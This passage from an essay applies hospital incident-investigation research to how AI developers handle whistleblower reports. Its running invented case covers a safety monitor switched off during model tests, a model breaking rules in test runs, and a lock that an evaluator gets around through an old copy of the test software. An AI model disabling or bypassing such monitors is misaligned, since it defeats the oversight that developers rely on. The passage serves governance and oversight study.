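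Developers were much less ready to change release dates. Microsoft kept selling its image generator, and OpenAI's executives gave the release date as their reason for pressing on with the tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1, in September. These delays affected important products, but they came after a serious incident or a worrying finding about the model itself. There is no public case in which an employee's warning alone delayed a release.

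Authority over testing seems to have changed least. OpenAI's staff can now stop a dangerous run, but its leadership still makes the final decision on whether to release a model. In the invented case, the company would probably correct the false sentence in its safety report within a day, but it would find it much harder to let someone outside the chain of command overrule the executive who set the date.

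### What public cases can't show

A case usually becomes public only after somebody has gone outside the company or something has gone badly wrong, so the last column of the table does not prove that AI developers change only under outside pressure.

Suppose two companies each receive 100 internal reports of problems, each from a different employee. Managers at the first company fix 90 of the problems, and five of the other ten employees go to the press. Managers at the second fix only ten, and five of the other 90 employees go to the press. Outsiders would see five cases at each company, all of them failures of the internal channel, and the public record would not show that the first company had fixed nine times as many problems.

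The column on speed has a milder version of the same problem. Journalists can easily see that a company has dropped a clause, but they may never hear that it has given a safety team the power to stop a test. OpenAI says many of its new training methods were in development well before the Hugging Face incident, and some may have begun with an employee's complaint. AIWI also didn't ask any of the companies for their accounts, so its collection may be missing changes that only the companies know about.

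Developers could correct this by publishing the same fields for reports that never reached the press, leaving out names and waiting long enough to protect the people involved. The invented company could publish this entry: "An employee reported that a monitor was off during tests. The company turned it back on within a day, paused the tests for three days, and corrected its safety report before the release on day 24. There was no outside pressure."

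## Why reform stalls, and how to make a correction last

By the release on day 24, the company in the invented case has turned the monitor back on and corrected its safety report. But the company hasn't changed what led the head of testing to switch the monitor off. The monitor still slows the runs, and the next model is due in four months.

Organisations let corrections lapse for several reasons, most of which leave signs that a board can look for before the problem returns. The evidence is strongest for hospitals, where researchers have read hundreds of investigation reports. The evidence for some of the other causes comes from only a few well-documented failures.

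### Managers who do not hear bad news

Several public inquiries into British healthcare failures found that staff had raised concerns, often for a long time, and managers had ignored them. *Deafening silence?* (Jones and Kelly, 2014) argues that researchers nevertheless concentrate on why staff keep quiet. One Irish survey described a "culture of silence" in hospitals, although 70% of those who had seen poor care said they had reported it. Jones and Kelly think this looks more like a "deaf effect", in which staff speak and managers disregard them.

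The 70% figure is self-reported, and some people may remember a passing remark as a report. Even so, a company that responds to every failure by urging staff to speak up may be working on the wrong problem. Ignoring reports can also discourage people from speaking up later. Research by AIWI suggests that AI employees suspect a report would achieve nothing or even be a trap.

A board can look for a second report on the same subject, especially if nobody answered the first in writing. Cleary and Doyle, in *Whistleblowing Need not Occur if Internal Voices Are Heard*, call for "hearer courage" from those who receive concerns. A procedure can't make managers courageous, but a company can require a manager who receives a safety warning to record their decision and the reasons for it. It can also send any second warning on the subject to someone else.

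### Getting used to a warning sign

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had first found damage to one of these seals in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how engineers and managers responded when shuttles came back with damaged seals. They studied the damage, decided the design could tolerate it and recorded the decision properly. Vaughan did not find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules. Each decision made the next one easier, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, but they were arguing against years of official approvals, including their own company's.

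Safe flights made the O-ring damage look harmless, but they were weak evidence. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before the Challenger disaster. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only a per-flight risk of loss above about 12%.

The invented company has set a precedent by releasing a model after the panel found two runs in which the model broke the rules. The decision was defensible, but the next duty executive may treat two such runs as normal and consider accepting three. The company should therefore state in writing that the decision applies only to this model. Any exception to the safety framework should expire with the model it was made for, and someone new should decide on the next exception. If a team asks for the same exception twice, the board should either enforce the rule or openly change it.

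### Attention moves from the problem to the person

*RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide to hospital investigations from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, quotes a NASA safety panel on the risk of looking for someone to blame. Punishing a person "gives a false sense of confidence" because the organisation thinks it has removed the problem while the cause remains.

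Hospital investigators know this advice but still find it hard to follow. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) reviewed 300 Australian investigations of the most serious incidents from 2022 and 2023. They classified 47% of the contributing factors as concerning people, such as a nurse's decision or poor communication in a team. In 32 investigations, these were the only factors. Investigators identified a median of two contributing factors per investigation, whereas in recent research on aviation incidents, specialists in how people work with equipment typically found 15 or 16.

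After a disclosure, attention can shift to the motives of the whistleblower or the person accused. To return to the problem, investigators can ask whether another competent person in the same job would probably have done the same thing. Another person probably would have switched off the monitor too.

The head of testing may still be at fault. IHI excludes deliberately unsafe acts from its safety reviews and leaves them to a separate process. It also bars managers from using a review's findings to punish staff, who would otherwise stop talking to investigators. The invented company can similarly keep the lawyer's findings about the head of testing in a separate file, so that the decision on discipline doesn't delay the repair.

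### Policies adopted for show

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them, then shield their daily work from those rules. Researchers call this decoupling. Later work distinguishes rules that people ignore from rules that people follow but that have no effect. The second kind is harder to notice, because an auditor who checks whether people follow the rules will find that they do.

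Decoupling can happen without bad faith. In almost every investigation that Bowditch and colleagues read, the investigators said they had looked at the whole system, but only 19% of the contributing factors concerned the organisation. Investigators used AcciMap, a leading method for analysing whole systems, in 1% of cases.

Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, found something similar when they studied England's national patient safety investigator, which can make recommendations but can't enforce them. It publishes the replies it receives, hoping that publicity will put pressure on the organisations concerned. One investigator there said that some replies sound positive but make it obvious that "they're not going to do anything".

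An AI developer's board could ask for the last three decisions that a safety policy changed. If nobody can name one, the policy may be for show, or the company may not have needed to use it. A drill can show which is true. With the safety committee's permission, someone switches off a safety monitor in a harmless test and times how long anyone takes to react.

### Lawyers limit what staff write down

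General Motors took more than ten years to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving and disable the airbags. In 2014 the lawyer Anton Valukas investigated the delay for the company. Some employees told him they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. Whether or not the lawyers had said so, the lack of notes left the next person to work on the switch with less information.

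Google, which trains frontier models, has had a similar habit in another area. In August 2024, a federal judge who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search also criticised it for avoiding a paper trail. Google had trained staff to avoid certain words, and for years it deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to save them. The case was about competition, so it doesn't show that Google's safety teams work this way.

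Lawyers have reason to worry about what staff write, because a jury may one day read a careless message calling a model "a disaster waiting to happen". They can reduce this risk by teaching staff to write what they saw, what they inferred and how sure they are. Lawyers may suggest clearer wording but shouldn't be able to delete a fact. Minutes that list a safety meeting's topics but none of its decisions are a bad sign.

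### Release dates and competitors

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a cycle at technology companies including Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then executives lose interest and gradually cut the funding. Some staff protest, then the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The article identifies the same cycle at OpenAI in 2024, when several safety researchers left. This is one journalist's summary of a few companies, and teams that kept their funding would not have made the news.

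OpenAI's executives reportedly told the two employees who asked for more monitoring that the tests had to stay on schedule. Competition strengthens the temptation to skip monitoring, and a single company can't remove that pressure. If monitoring adds a fifth to the computing cost of a test, as OpenAI estimates, a rival that skips it can test more cheaply.

A developer can stop its corrections from competing with its next release. The simplest way is to reserve time and computing for the correction before anyone announces a release date, and to make the correction a condition of the release. The board should worry if the developer keeps postponing the deadline for a correction but not the release date.

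### Fixes nobody owns

When a safeguard is everyone's responsibility, each person can easily assume that someone else is looking after it. *Experience feedback committees*, a study of French hospitals, examined 206 corrective actions. Nobody was in charge of 22% of them, and only 26% had a deadline. *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths* covers 140 hospital reviews in the UK and Ireland. Only 55% of the reviews gave a timeline and a person responsible, and 14% included an audit. The hospitals are unlikely to have thought these deaths unimportant.

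The problem is worse when a recommendation goes to a whole organisation. One of the English investigators told Peerally and colleagues that they spent half their time working out who to speak to in some big national bodies.

A board can easily spot this cause of stalled reform by checking whether the "owner" column lists a team or committee. IHI's rule is that each action needs one person with the authority and resources to carry it out.

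### The action hierarchy

Even a fix with an owner and a deadline may be too weak to last. In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs created the action hierarchy, which ranks corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The department modelled it on a ranking that factories and other workplaces had used for decades.

Weaker actions include training, warnings and new policies. Checklists and software alerts are intermediate. Stronger actions change the equipment or process so that the mistake becomes difficult or impossible. For example, a hospital can buy tubes that won't connect to the wrong device. IHI recommends at least one intermediate or stronger action in every review. It accepts weaker ones as a supplement or stopgap, but considers them unlikely to work for long by themselves.

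Having two nurses calculate a dose independently ranks as intermediate, while having one nurse check another's calculation ranks as weaker. This makes sense because a checker tends to follow the first person's reasoning. The "stronger" ranking for visible support from leaders is harder to justify, since that support depends entirely on people.

Here is how the ranking might apply to the switched-off monitor:

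| Strength | Possible action | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker** | an email reminding staff to leave the monitor on | new staff never see it |
| **Weaker** | a written rule that only the safety officer may approve switching it off | someone in a hurry doesn't ask |
| **Intermediate** | a release checklist that asks for the monitor's logs | someone ticks the box without looking |
| **Intermediate** | an automatic alert to Compliance when the monitor stops | nobody reads the alerts |
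| **Stronger** | a test system that can't start a run without the monitor | staff run the tests on another system |
| **Stronger** | a faster monitor that no longer delays the tests | it misses more violations |

The same rule can be weak or strong depending on how a company enforces it. Bowditch and colleagues give the example of an electronic patient record in which only a senior doctor can authorise changes to the criteria for calling an emergency team. They class this as strong because the software enforces it. The safety officer's approval would likewise move from the second row of the table to the fifth if the test system enforced it.

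### What hospitals choose

A root cause analysis is an investigation that looks for the underlying reasons for an incident and recommends changes. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, rated all 1,137 recommendations from 227 such analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. Only 8% were strong, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation at all. Later studies found much the same:

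| Study | Recommendations from | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 analyses in Victoria, 2010–2015 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 investigations in three Australian states, 2022–2023 | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Peerally and colleagues | 22 national reports in England, 2021–2022 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The English figures are based on only 39 recommendations, and a national body may reasonably ask for a new policy and leave hospitals to design the stronger fix. But the pattern extends beyond these two countries. Lea, Lawton, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care*, reviewed research from several countries and judged that fewer than 7% of recommendations might count as strong.

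Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 analyses that an American teaching hospital carried out over eight years. Of these, 106 proposed solutions, 499 in total. (The abstract gives the total as 731, but the percentages match 499.) The most common solutions were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). Training, reinforcing or changing a policy, and counselling staff together made up 51%, and all of these would count as weaker under the hierarchy.

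In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators concluded that the policy on counting sponges was effective "as written", blamed human error and proposed reminding staff of the policy. Over eight years, the hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left inside patients.

Such incidents may have recurred because the solutions were weak, as Kellogg and colleagues suggest, but their study can't prove it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so the 25 cases amount to roughly one in 11,000 operations, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the reminders. The researchers also didn't check whether the hospital carried out its proposals.

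Reports of medication errors show a similar pattern. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* rated what staff proposed and what the organisation then did. Most of the proposals and actions were weak or vague, or didn't specify anything to be done.

### Is the ranking right?

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that a ranking of safety measures from other industries suits hospitals. They classified 42 measures that four British hospital teams had planned after looking for hazards in advance, and 35 were weak on a similar hierarchy. They think this may reflect a flaw in the hierarchy rather than poor design by hospitals, because the hierarchy groups a dull lecture with a realistic simulation as "training" and doesn't account for whether a measure fits the hazard. If staff make a mistake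 because they don't know how to do a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment.

No trial appears to have settled the matter. Kellogg and colleagues, who favour stronger actions, acknowledge that no trial had tested root cause analysis or its solutions. The ranking rests mostly on engineering experience and the reasonable idea that people forget things.

For AI developers, the hierarchy is probably a good guide to problems like the switched-off monitor. The head of testing knew about the monitor and had a reason to disable it, so training would not address the cause. Strong fixes are also unusually easy to make in software, since adding a lock to a program takes much less work than rebuilding a hospital ward. The hierarchy is less useful when the problem is poor judgement, such as a team that keeps underestimating a risk. A lock can't prevent that, so the company may have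 to rely on independent reviewers and check more often whether they help.

A strong fix can address the wrong problem. For example, a lock guarantees that the monitor is running, but it doesn't fix a monitor that misses half the violations.

### Where well-founded reports get lost

Suppose an AI developer receives 100 well-founded safety reports over several years. It investigates 80% of them and substantiates 70% of those. It acts on 70% of the substantiated reports, and half of those actions are strong:

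100 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 20

Only about 20 of the 100 reports end with a strong fix, even though none of these rates seems disgraceful on its own. If only 70% of people who see a problem report it, as in the Irish survey, then about 14 of every 100 problems that staff notice get a strong fix.

The assumption that half the actions are strong is generous. In Hibbert and colleagues' study, about 27% of analyses had at least one strong recommendation, and Bowditch and colleagues found 20%. Even if managers carried out every strong recommendation, the developer would end up with 11 strong fixes at the first rate or 8 at the second.

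The developer needs to know what each improvement costs to decide which step to improve first. The prices below are invented. Each row shows the effect of raising one rate by ten percentage points while the others stay the same. The last column includes $150,000 to build each additional strong fix.

| Step to improve | Extra work | Cost of that work | Extra strong fixes | Total cost per extra fix |
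|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate more reports (80% to 90%) | 10 investigations at $60,000 | $600,000 | 2.5 | $395,000 |
| Substantiate more of them (70% to 80%) | outside experts for 80 investigations, at $20,000 each | $1,600,000 | 2.8 | $720,000 |
| Act on more of them (70% to 80%) | someone to follow up 56 cases, at $15,000 each | $840,000 | 2.8 | $450,000 |
| **Make more of the actions strong (50% to 60%)** | an engineer to help design 39 actions, at $15,000 each | $590,000 | 3.9 | **$300,000** |

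Strengthening the actions is the best investment here, partly because that step has the lowest rate. The number of fixes gained by improving one step depends on the other three rates, so a ten-point improvement adds the most fixes at the step with the lowest rate. If only 20% of actions were strong, as in the Australian hospitals, investigating more reports would cost about $760,000 per extra fix, while strengthening the actions would still cost $300,000 per extra fix. The two would cost about the same if 80% of actions were strong.

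If design help cost more than about $25,000 per action, the developer would do better to investigate more reports. The calculation also gives every report equal weight, although one of the 20 that nobody investigated could be the most serious.

### The closure procedure

A case should stay open until the company has done seven things. The dates count from the Monday of the engineer's report.

| Requirement | In the invented case |
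|---|---|
| **A named owner** with the authority to make the change | the head of the computing platform, who doesn't report to the head of testing |
| **A deadline** before the next release | day 60 |
| **A budget** for building and running the fix | $100,000 to build a lock; $600,000 a year to run the monitor |
| **A test of effect** by someone other than the owner | an outside evaluator, by day 75 |
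| **The whistleblower's comment** on the fix and the test | through the anonymous channel, by day 82 |
| **Board sign-off**, or a written refusal | the safety committee, on day 90 |
| **A recheck** six months later | about day 270 |

The test should check both whether someone carried out the corrective action and whether it worked. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, calls the first check a process measure and the second an outcome measure in its *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions*. In the invented case, the process measure is the share of risky runs in which the monitor was on. For an outcome measure, the evaluator can plant 40 known violations in the test records and count how many the monitor catches. The company should set the pass mark for each measure before the test.

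Under IHI's guidance, the chief executive or another senior manager approves or rejects each proposed action. Anyone who rejects one must give the investigators a reason, so they can design a replacement. This rule is useful for AI developers too. An executive may have good grounds for refusing an expensive fix, but must then accept the remaining risk under their own name rather than let the proposal lapse.

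Six months is the minimum for a recheck. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American association of healthcare risk managers, advises a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the investigators' last meeting, and audits to confirm that the change has lasted for 12 to 18 months. A developer that releases a model every four months should also measure the time in releases, because the pressure before each release tests the fix.

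A company could require all seven steps for every substantiated report about a safety risk or a breach of its framework. They would be excessive for smaller matters, such as a typing error in a safety report, which Compliance could close after one independent check.

### What to publish

Outsiders can't judge any of this by reading a policy. The list below combines measures that AIWI and IHI recommend with a few that follow from the causes above. Since companies will want to look good, the list also gives the easiest way to make each figure misleadingly favorable.

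| Measure | How a company could flatter it |
|---|---|
| Safety reports received, and the shares investigated, substantiated, acted on and given a strong fix | by relabelling safety reports as personal grievances |
| Median time from report to decision, and models released while a report was open | by starting the clock when an investigator accepts the case |
| Share of corrections finished by their first deadline | by reporting only the latest deadline |
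| Share of fixes still working at the recheck | by rechecking only the easy ones |
| Repeat reports on the same subject | by merging them into one case |
| Retaliation complaints, and the share of whistleblowers who left within two years | by omitting contractors and people who settled |
| Whistleblowers' satisfaction, and the number of appeals | by asking only those who still work there |
| Share of staff who know and trust the channel | by surveying people straight after training |

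An outside auditor should check the definitions behind the published figures as well as the arithmetic. A low number of appeals or reports can mean that whistleblowers have given up. Because the hypothetical company receives perhaps ten safety reports a year, it should publish three-year totals so that nobody can identify a colleague from the figures.

### Closing the engineer's case

The head of the computing platform finishes the lock on day 57. From then on, the test system cannot start a risky run unless the monitor is on.

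The evaluator tries 20 ways to get around the lock, and one works because an old copy of the test software on a research cluster still runs without the monitor. The platform team removes that copy, and the evaluator tries again on day 74 without success. The monitor catches 22 of the 40 planted violations, short of the 30 needed to pass, so its maintainers have to improve it before the next release.

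On day 81, the engineer comments that the lock works but the monitor still makes the runs about a fifth longer, so the next head of testing will look for another way to save time. Nobody had asked about this, because the investigation was about whether the monitor was on. On day 90, the safety committee approves the lock, but it also orders enough extra computing for monitored tests to finish on schedule and keeps the case open until the next three models are out.

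At the recheck on day 270, the evaluator finds that the monitor was on in every risky run for the first two of those models. The monitor now catches 33 of 40 planted violations. The evaluator also notices that the test team has asked twice in six months to skip one slow group of tests. The safety officer refused both times, but the requests suggest that the schedule is still too tight, so the committee adds four days to it.

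The third model passes the same checks on about day 390. The company records the reasons for closing the case, sends them to the engineer through the anonymous channel and adds the result to its published figures. Until two years after that Monday, the outside reviewer continues to check decisions about the pay, position and access of all six people who could have written the report.
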